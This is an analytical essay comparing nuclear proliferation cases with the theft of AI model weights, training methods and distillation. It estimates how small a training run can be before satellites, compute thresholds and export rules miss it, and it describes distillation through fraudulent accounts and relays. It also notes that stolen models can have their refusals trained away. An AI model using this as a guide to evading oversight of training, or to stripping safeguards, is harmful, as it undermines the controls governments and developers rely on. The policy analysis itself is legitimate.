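The Libyan case began with stolen designs. In 1976 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a company involved in a Dutch enrichment plant, took Dutch and German centrifuge designs to Pakistan. These fast-spinning machines can enrich uranium enough for use in a bomb. Khan's laboratory used them to make the material for Pakistan's weapons, and he later sold the technology to other countries through the laboratory's network of suppliers.

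The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces Libya's dealings with Khan to January 1984, when a senior Libyan official turned down an offer of centrifuge technology as too demanding for the country. Libya bought some designs and components in 1991. In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges of a simple type, with parts for 200 more. Libya had its first centrifuge working by October 2000. It then ordered 5,000 centrifuges of a more advanced model and later raised the order to 10,000. Parts for these began arriving in bulk in December 2002, but without the rotors, the parts that spin. Libya also imported about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, and in late 2001 or early 2002 it received documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon.

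Libya reported none of this, and inspectors did not find it. When its safeguards agreement took effect in 1980, the country had declared a research reactor and a small experimental assembly, both at the Tajura research centre. Between 1984 and 1990, Libya secretly irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the declared reactor and separated a little plutonium next door.

American and British intelligence services uncovered the purchases by infiltrating Khan's network. *Case Study*, a 2005 chapter on Libya by a US presidential commission, called this infiltration critical and said technical collection, such as satellite images, had added little on the nuclear side. By 2000 the agencies knew of centrifuge shipments bound for Libya, but they waited about three years to close the network so they could learn more about it. The weapon documents and most of the advanced parts arrived during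 that time. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities helped divert the *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, to an Italian port. On 19 December Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme.

The commission considered the seizure a critical factor in that decision. But Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, also wanted better economic relations with the West, and the programme was making little progress. American analysts had overestimated it. In 1999 they thought Libya could have a bomb by 2015, and in 2001 they moved the date up to 2007. Inspections later showed that the 2007 date was unrealistic. The commission concluded that the analysts had equated buying parts with being able to use them.

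### A reactor in Syria

Syria had foreign help with a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how clues to it accumulated slowly. North Korean nuclear specialists had probably begun working with Syria as early as 1997, and construction started around 2001. American intelligence narrowed the search to eastern Syria in 2005. Analysts then found a large building on satellite images, but its exterior was already complete, and a false roof and thin outer walls hid its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The images showed no sign of the ventilation, power supply or cooling that a reactor needs.

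The officials became sure only in spring 2007, after they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building. Windows and ducts in the photographs matched those in the satellite images. Israel bombed the site on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA regretted that nobody had given its inspectors a chance to examine the building before it was destroyed. Syria let them visit once, in June 2008, after it had demolished and buried the remains. Syria said the building had been a missile facility. According to Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, the agency concluded three years later that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board found Syria in breach of its obligations.

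The fuel stayed hidden until July 2026, when the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's told the IAEA about a storage site where inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). The IAEA also established that Syria had made the fuel at its own undeclared plant. Grossi described the reactor as "almost completed" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

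North Korea's help spared Syria much of the design work, but Syria still had to pour concrete, lay pipes to the river and make tonnes of fuel. Even with all that work to detect, outsiders needed informants or spies with cameras to establish what the building was.

### Missiles bought ready-made

Saudi Arabia also acquired missiles without having to build them. King Fahd decided to buy them in 1985, when Iran and Iraq were firing missiles at each other's cities. China was willing to sell its DF-3, which had a range of about 3,000 kilometres and was built to carry nuclear warheads. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Reported Ballistic Missile Sale to Saudi Arabia* puts the price at $3 billion to $3.5 billion for a version with conventional warheads.

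China delivered the first missiles in 1987, hidden in a shipment of weapons that Saudi Arabia had bought for Iraq, according to *Saudi Rattles Its Saber*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). American agencies had noticed signs of Chinese arms going to Saudi Arabia but assumed they were passing through to another country. In March 1988, nearly two years after the deal, an official who tracked new airstrips thought that a site in a reconnaissance photograph resembled a Chinese missile base, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Threat to Mideast Military Balance*. (NTI dates the discovery to January.) A source in Congress suspected that an informant had tipped off the agencies first.

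Watching Saudi industry would not have revealed the missiles, because the country couldn't build them and had no factory to photograph. The purchase also broke no supplier rule binding either country. NTI's *Saudi Arabia Missile Overview* points out that China and Saudi Arabia were both outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. The missiles were discovered because they needed bases.

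Even after finding the bases, American officials quoted at the time thought Saudi Arabia had bought 20 to 24 missiles, while a later CIA count put the number at about 40. Saudi Arabia refused to let them inspect the site, so they had to rely partly on assurances that the warheads were conventional. The White House (1989) also drew confidence from Saudi Arabia's lack of significant nuclear facilities. Saudi Arabia had finished missiles, but its lack of bomb material still limited what it could do with them.

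### What the repairs achieved

After Iraq, the IAEA began looking for undeclared work as well as missing material. In May 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement that states may choose to accept. States that accept it must declare some activities that involve no nuclear material, such as manufacturing centrifuge parts, and report exports of certain equipment. They must also give inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors increasingly wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, a technique called environmental sampling, because traces of uranium work are hard to remove completely.

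Sampling has produced the clearest results. In Libya, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium. Libya said it had never enriched any and that the particles came from second-hand equipment. In 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA centrifuge components for comparison, and the analysis supported Libya's explanation. At Al Kibar in Syria, samples contained processed uranium even though Syria had cleared the site months earlier. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this improbable given the particles' shape and distribution. In both countries, inspectors took their samples only after someone else had pointed them to the programme.

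The Additional Protocol is harder to credit with a discovery here. Libya agreed to apply it ten days after its public confession. The extra visits helped the IAEA check Libya's account, but the agency could describe much of it only as "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement. Members of Khan's network later revealed early contacts that Libya had left out. Syria answered the remaining questions only after a change of government.

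Supplier controls seem to have slowed buyers more than stopped them. A UN embargo in 1992 delayed Libya's first deal with Khan, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later received some of it. Khan's network obtained goods from entities in 13 countries. In 1986, engineers on another Libyan project designed nuclear facilities without knowing who the client was, only that the climate would be hot and dry. According to Arms Control Today, IAEA officials said the search of the intercepted ship *BBC China* had missed another container of centrifuge parts.

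Intelligence work produced most of the discoveries in all three cases. The presidential commission praised the work on Libya but doubted that the American agencies were well placed to repeat it. The three cases also cover only transfers that were discovered, so they can't show how many went undetected.

### Designs, fissile material and weights

Stolen weights can be copied as easily as a weapon design, but, like a finished missile, they can be used almost as soon as they arrive. This combination makes the nuclear record less reassuring than it looks.

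| | Weapon design | Fissile material | Finished missile | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied at almost no cost | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Missing from the owner's stock after a theft | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the holder still needs | Fissile material, workshops, specialists | A design, workshops, specialists | Bases, crews, warheads | Chips, a few engineers |

For about two years, Libya had documents on building a nuclear weapon but no enriched uranium to put in one. Producing the uranium would have taken thousands of working centrifuges, so monitoring production still gave other states some influence over whether Libya got a weapon. A thief who has a model's weights doesn't have to produce anything, and the chips needed to run the model are ordinary commercial goods. Sixteen are enough for a model like DeepSeek's V3, and the thief can reuse them to run the next stolen model.

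Chips are more like fissile material when a thief wants to run a stolen model at large scale. Running each additional copy takes more chips, just as each additional bomb takes more uranium. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies a thief runs much better than they can prevent the thief from running the model at all.

A lack of skill limited the nuclear buyers as much as a lack of material did. Libya needed about three years to get from 20 assembled centrifuges to one successful test, and analysts were wrong to assume that it could use whatever it bought. Outside engineers matched DeepSeek's serving system in about two months, with the help of its papers and some of its code. A competent agency with stolen weights and suitable chips would usually be able to use them.

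The delays also gave intelligence agencies more time to detect the projects. The United States took about six years from the start of construction to identify the Syrian reactor, but still did so before the reactor ran. The Saudi missiles needed bases that took months to build. A thief who already has the chips can run a stolen model within days, so a discovery after six years would come too late to prevent its use.

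Accounting is weaker for weights than for uranium because copying a file leaves the original in place. Physical searches are weaker too, since V3 fits on a hard drive, and Syria kept even 73 tonnes of uranium metal from inspectors for almost 19 years. Inspectors also can't swab a server room for traces of a model, because running one leaves no particles.

If inspectors obtain the file, however, the weights may be better evidence than any swab. Comparing them with the victim's model could show the origin of a lightly altered copy, whereas the IAEA has never been able to confirm where Libya's uranium hexafluoride came from. This comparison, like the one with Pakistan's centrifuge parts, requires someone to supply a genuine sample.

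Another weakness of Khan's business was that it depended on manufacturers, shippers, bankers and middlemen, whom spies could recruit or follow. A theft of weights may lack this weakness, because an intelligence agency that breaks into a developer's network and keeps the model for itself doesn't need such intermediaries. If the agency sold copies, however, any buyer or broker might reveal the theft.

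Reselling stolen weights would also make the theft much harder to undo. Libya handed over its weapon documents, and the IAEA put them under seal outside the country. But the agency found that Khan's network held much of its sensitive information in electronic form, which made it easier to spread. Inspectors had no way to count the copies of those files as they could count the centrifuges shipped out of Libya.

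## Stolen methods and copied outputs

Libya had to build centrifuges before it could use its stolen designs, which gave spies time to notice. A thief who takes AI methods instead of weights, or who trains a model on a rival's outputs, also has to do a training run, but that run may be small enough to stay under legal thresholds and go undetected by satellites.

### Less compute for the same result

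The compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling as researchers find better model designs, data and training procedures. They call this algorithmic progress. If an old method needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10^24, the new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of nine.

Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to train a given model falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, so the cost of training a given model falls almost fourfold a year.

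Later estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) derives its rate from a common scale of model capability. With compute held fixed, models gained 0.297 units a year on this scale, while multiplying compute by 2.7 was worth 0.168 units. That gives:

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6-fold less compute per year

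Estimates ranged from no progress to 50-fold a year, depending on the assumptions. For the models with the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate was ninefold, with a range from threefold to 40-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, dispute that algorithmic progress has a single rate. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main innovations of those years and found a gain of less than tenfold. Innovations they didn't test might add less than another tenfold. On these estimates, small training runs became at most 100 times more efficient, or about 1.5-fold a year.

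Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more as runs get larger. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, and they learned to divide compute better between model size and data. However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for frontier runs are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill, who argues that biased historical data may have inflated the 22,000-fold estimate about tenfold. With that correction, the average gain falls to twofold a year.

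If efficiency gains depend on scale, stolen methods help a thief with thousands of chips more than one with 16. The methods may also help less in combination than their separate gains suggest. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' tests, a set of improvements together raised efficiency 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

### A training run with a two-year lead

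Suppose a thief steals methods two years ahead of the public state of the art and wants a model that would take 10^26 FLOP with public methods. At threefold a year, the thief needs:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 3) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is far below the Californian and New York thresholds and only just above the European one. The table assumes a 90-day run on H100s at 40% utilisation and shows how much depends on the rate.

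| Yearly rate of progress | Saving from a two-year lead | Size of the run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stolen methods | None | 10^26 | 32,000 | 41 MW |
| 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 4.4 × 10^25 | 14,000 | 18 MW |
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,100 | 10 MW |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 4.6 MW |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.2 MW |
| 9-fold | 81-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | 0.5 MW |

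Satellite analysts start to miss sites below about 10 megawatts, so they lose sight of the thief at a rate of about twofold. At ninefold, a Chinese thief could even rent the chips abroad and stay below the threshold of about 760 H100s in America's November rule.

Two years is a generous assumption, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States stopped AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the lead in methods is also six months, a threefold yearly improvement would cut the computation needed by a factor of only 1.7. The run would still need about 19,000 chips and 24 megawatts, although at 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP it would be below California's threshold. A country with no strong AI company would gain more from stolen methods, but it would have fewer engineers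 able to use them.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own AI company. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

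Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge upheld the trade-secret counts, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor.

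The files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, and included chip designs. Such information mostly helps someone build and run a big cluster. Better software might raise utilisation and shorten a training run, but the run would use just as many FLOP and cross the same legal thresholds. A better training recipe, by contrast, would reduce the number of FLOP needed.

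The value of the files is unclear. Prosecutors said Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but he may have exaggerated to attract investment. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Even so, the copying went on for almost a year, and Ding was still working at Google eight months after it ended. He also pitched to investors, ran a company and applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, all conspicuous things that an employee quietly passing the same pages to an intelligence agency would not have done.

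Limits on outgoing data wouldn't have helped much either. Two thousand pages of plain text come to about six megabytes, though diagrams would add to that. At the limit of one megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart propose for pods of chips, copying out the text could take under a minute, compared with 62 days for V3's weights.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation requires a great many questions but no break-in. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), which carries Reuters' report on the letter, dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account. A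 keen human user might send that many, so Anthropic had to recognise the accounts as a group.

The company called it the largest such campaign it knew of against its models. In February, the company had attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described the wider practice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named those four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide who is asking, and grey-market relays known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If an American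 company blocked one route, the Chinese companies' software switched to another. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but do not claim that it directed them.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called it a deliberate attack on China's AI development (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected the charges in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. It said the charges lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Independent researchers also pointed to the lack of public evidence about Kimi K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s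 Kimi K3*, 2026).

Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports a more specific defence from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. He points out that Anthropic released Fable on 1 July and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 15 July, and jokes that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. His argument works well against the claim that Moonshot copied the whole model from Fable, but less well against the agencies' allegation that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable data in training. A developer can add such data in the last stage, which may take only days. Some people also seem to have had access to Fable before July, since Anthropic disabled it worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June.

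### What the copied answers contain

The computation for that last stage is small. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges with Claude produced 1,000 tokens of useful text, the whole collection would have 28.8 billion tokens. Training a model like V3 on all of it once would take:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 28.8 billion tokens ≈ 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about as much compute as DeepSeek used to post-train V3, and below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. The student model needs a main training run first, but a distiller who starts from an open-weight model can build on a run someone else has already done and never needs a large one of their own.

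DeepSeek measured how well this can work when it released R1 in January 2025. It trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 samples, most of them written by R1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled this way solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek taught a model of the same size to reason by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47%. The distilled model lagged further behind R1 on a test of graduate-level science questions, at 62.1% against 71.5%, so it picked up much of R1's way of reasoning but less of its knowledge.

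DeepSeek had an advantage over outsiders because it could see all of R1's reasoning. American companies often hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and the agencies describe prompts meant to extract it. Outsiders also get answers only to the questions they think to ask. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said only that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also warned that distillation can strip away safeguards.

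Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about, and can study or retrain it without the victim's knowledge. A distiller depends on access to the victim's service, which the victim can cut off, and can't copy a model that its developer uses only internally. A thief can take that model's weights if they are badly protected.

Distillation is harder to prove afterwards, though. An inspector who compared the student model's weights with the victim's would find them unrelated. The evidence is in the victim's records of who queried its model and what they asked.

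### The surprise of DeepSeek-R1

R1 did a lot to persuade people that a small run could produce a strong model. DeepSeek had reportedly built it for less than $6 million, and technology shares fell on 27 January 2025 amid doubts about what other AI companies were worth, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. Commentators called it a Sputnik moment.

The $5.6 million price given for R1 was misleading from the start. It comes from the technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on, and covers only V3's training, at $2 per chip-hour. It leaves out research, trial runs, the purchase of the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

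NSA, CISA and FBI add that the figure excludes the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation, and Just Security similarly concludes that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. But DeepSeek probably paid very little for the data. Even at $75 per million tokens, 150,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $11,000. DeepSeek also queried other companies' models, but the bill would have to be hundreds of times larger to change the figure much. The research that the answers saved matters more, though nobody outside DeepSeek can easily measure it. The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 doesn't show how much was saved either. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1 and could have helped only with later versions.

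The large saving in compute is easier to check. V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twelfth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, and by DeepSeek's account V3 was the better model. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the expected saving over five months is only 1.6-fold. Part of the difference is due to Meta's choice of a design that uses every parameter for every token, which takes more compute. DeepSeek's engineering and training on other companies' model outputs may both explain some of the rest, but an observer who knows only the compute and the test scores can't separate their effects.

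Foreign governments could at least see that their estimates had been wrong, because DeepSeek published R1. If DeepSeek had kept the model private, they would have had little reason to revise those estimates based on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

### Remedies and what they cost

Regulators could lower the compute thresholds. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, they would have to divide a threshold by three every year to keep covering that capability. To also catch a thief whose stolen methods are two years ahead of public ones, they would first have to divide it by nine, from 10^26 to about 10^25. Honest developers using public methods would then face the same duties for models about two years behind the ones that worried the regulators. Meanwhile, the compute used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International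 AI Safety Report 2026*, so even a fixed threshold covers more developers over time, which puts pressure on regulators to raise it.

MIRI's draft starts much lower, banning runs above 10^24 FLOP. It estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, honest developers could match R1 within the limit about 15 months after its release, and a thief with a two-year lead could do so immediately, with 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Getting R1's abilities from a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would take about five and a half years of progress at threefold a year, or a little over three at sixfold. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it would take longer, because small runs benefit less from this progress. A threshold low enough to catch the 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP of distillation would also cover a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning.

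Capability-based triggers avoid this problem because they cover any model that shows dangerous capabilities in testing, however little compute went into it. The European Commission can already designate models this way. These triggers would suit published models such as R1 and Kimi K3, which anyone can test, but officials can't test a model that a thief keeps secret. Honest developers would also pay for more testing and wouldn't know before a run whether the rules would apply to the result.

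The draft treaty's restrictions on research address the cause more directly. If nobody develops better training methods, there are no new ones to steal, and the thresholds stay meaningful for longer. But restrictions can't take back methods that a thief already has, and they would preserve the thief's lead by stopping everyone else from catching up. The drawbacks are also much greater. The drafters concede that their agreement as a whole would give up useful AI, create some openings for authoritarian abuse, surrender the American lead and risk leaking secrets through inspections. Governments might accept those drawbacks to prevent superintelligence, but they are unlikely to accept them just to deal with stolen training methods.

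The AI companies can do more against distillation than any chip inspector can, because every question passes through their servers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, to share information with one another, and to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Identifying customers and limiting suspicious accounts seems fairer, though the transfer stations exist to defeat such checks.

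The law offers less protection. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls don't cover large-scale distillation. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that Washington's plans will frighten Chinese laboratories. Even if Anthropic closes all 25,000 accounts, whoever ran them will still have the model's answers.

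## How quickly a stolen model falls behind

Stolen weights and copied answers stay as they were when they were copied, while the victim goes on improving its models. Defenders of monitoring can therefore argue that theft matters little, because a stolen model falls behind the best models within months. A thief who wants to keep up has to break in again, risking discovery each time, or train a new model in a run large enough for regulators and spies to notice. On this view, a theft undermines the monitoring of training runs only temporarily.

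Outsiders can't observe how quickly a stolen model falls behind. The closest proxy they can measure is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. That lag is roughly how long a stolen model stays better than anything the thief could have downloaded for free.

### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026. It measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November,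 and it has grown by a day every day since, as it would for a stolen model.

Epoch AI instead calculates an average lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average of three months.

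CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. It treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. A model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with this probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

Each additional 200 points on the published scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of two months.

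Much of that difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI includes some whose questions are not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones. Epoch AI thinks that developers of open-weight models may tune them harder to the public tests. The longer lags are probably the better guide to what a theft is worth, since a thief wants the model for work that isn't in the public tests.

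Two other measurements concern cyberattack. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched each open-weight model with earlier closed ones on short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a lag on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them.

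| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on private tests | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
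| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability, on one day | 93 days |

Headlines have varied more than these figures. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) responded to Moonshot's Kimi K3 by noting that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the best American models.

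The evidence supports the claim that stolen models age fast fairly well, but not the claim that the thief must eventually carry out a training run large enough to be noticed. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) scores within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the AI Act's threshold. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times as much. On H100s at 40% utilisation, training K2.5 would occupy about 1,900 chips for 90 days and draw 2.4 megawatts, which satellite analysts would miss. A thief willing to stay half a year behind may therefore never need a conspicuous run.

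### A simple model of ageing

Suppose a thief copies the best public model on the day of its release and has it running at once. The frontier then advances at a steady pace, and the thief's lag is the time since the frontier stood where the thief stands now:

lag = months since the theft − months of progress gained by post-training

Open-weight models stay a constant distance behind, either the four months that Epoch AI found or CAISI's eight.

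Kimi gives some idea of what post-training can add. K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that its score on another Artificial Analysis index rose from 44 to 55 in about three months. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and K3.1 Pro, about 100 days later, was 64 days behind. The post-training was therefore worth about:

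100 + (95 − 64) = 131 days of frontier progress

That is a little over four months, though the gains were uneven. Kimi's score rose from 13% to 67% on a test of command-line work, but only from 23% to 25% on a physics test. A thief would probably gain less, because Moonshot is an experienced developer that knows its own model, and it was catching up, which is easier than pushing ahead. The table covers gains of two and four months, on the assumption that the post-training is finished within six months.

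| | Lag after 6 months | Lag after 12 months | Free models catch up if they trail by 4 months | Free models catch up if they trail by 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theft | 6 months | 12 months | After 4 months | After 8 months |
| One theft, post-training worth 2 months | 4 months | 10 months | After 6 months | After 10 months |
| One theft, post-training worth 4 months | 2 months | 8 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
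| A theft every 6 months | 6 months, then 0 | 6 months, then 0 | 4 months after each theft | Never |

After a single theft, how far the stolen model lags depends only on how much time has passed and how much the post-training adds. Post-training delays the point at which the model falls behind, but the model then falls behind just as quickly. A thief with the staff to keep improving the model would do better than the table indicates, though few models remain worth improving for long.

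The benefit of repeated theft depends more on the assumptions. A thief who breaks in twice a year has a model that is, on average, three months behind. That is a large improvement if free models trail by eight months. If they trail by four, a thief who switches to them whenever they are better averages 2.7 months, which is a small gain for two break-ins a year. If each stolen model is already two months old when the thief gets it running, the average lag is five months, and downloading free models that trail by four would be better. If one attempt fails, the lag grows to 12 months before the next.

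Mozilla's figures make it possible to turn months into ability. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so:

frontier's task length ÷ stolen model's task length = 2^(lag ÷ 5.5)

After six months, frontier models can do tasks 2.1 times as long as the stolen model can, and after a year, 4.5 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours in half of its attempts. On this trend, the frontier would be at about 54 hours a year after its release, while a stolen copy of Opus 4.6 could still do the 12-hour tasks.

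### Old models that are still dangerous

For some purposes the thief doesn't need the best model, only one that is good enough. Kimi K3 was well behind at hacking, reaching step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack, which UK AISI and CAISI estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. They conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. (The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.)

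GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that Mantell and Stewart place six to seven months behind on cyber tests, has also completed a task closer to real work. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it studied Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A theft removes that time, because the thief has the frontier model's hacking ability from the start and can train away its refusals. The stolen model becomes somewhat less useful for attack as newer models help defenders find and fix flaws, but this probably happens slowly against organisations that take months to install updates.

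Monitoring training also doesn't help much once a dangerous ability is old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. By then, people can get the ability without stealing or training a model.

### Models that nobody has released

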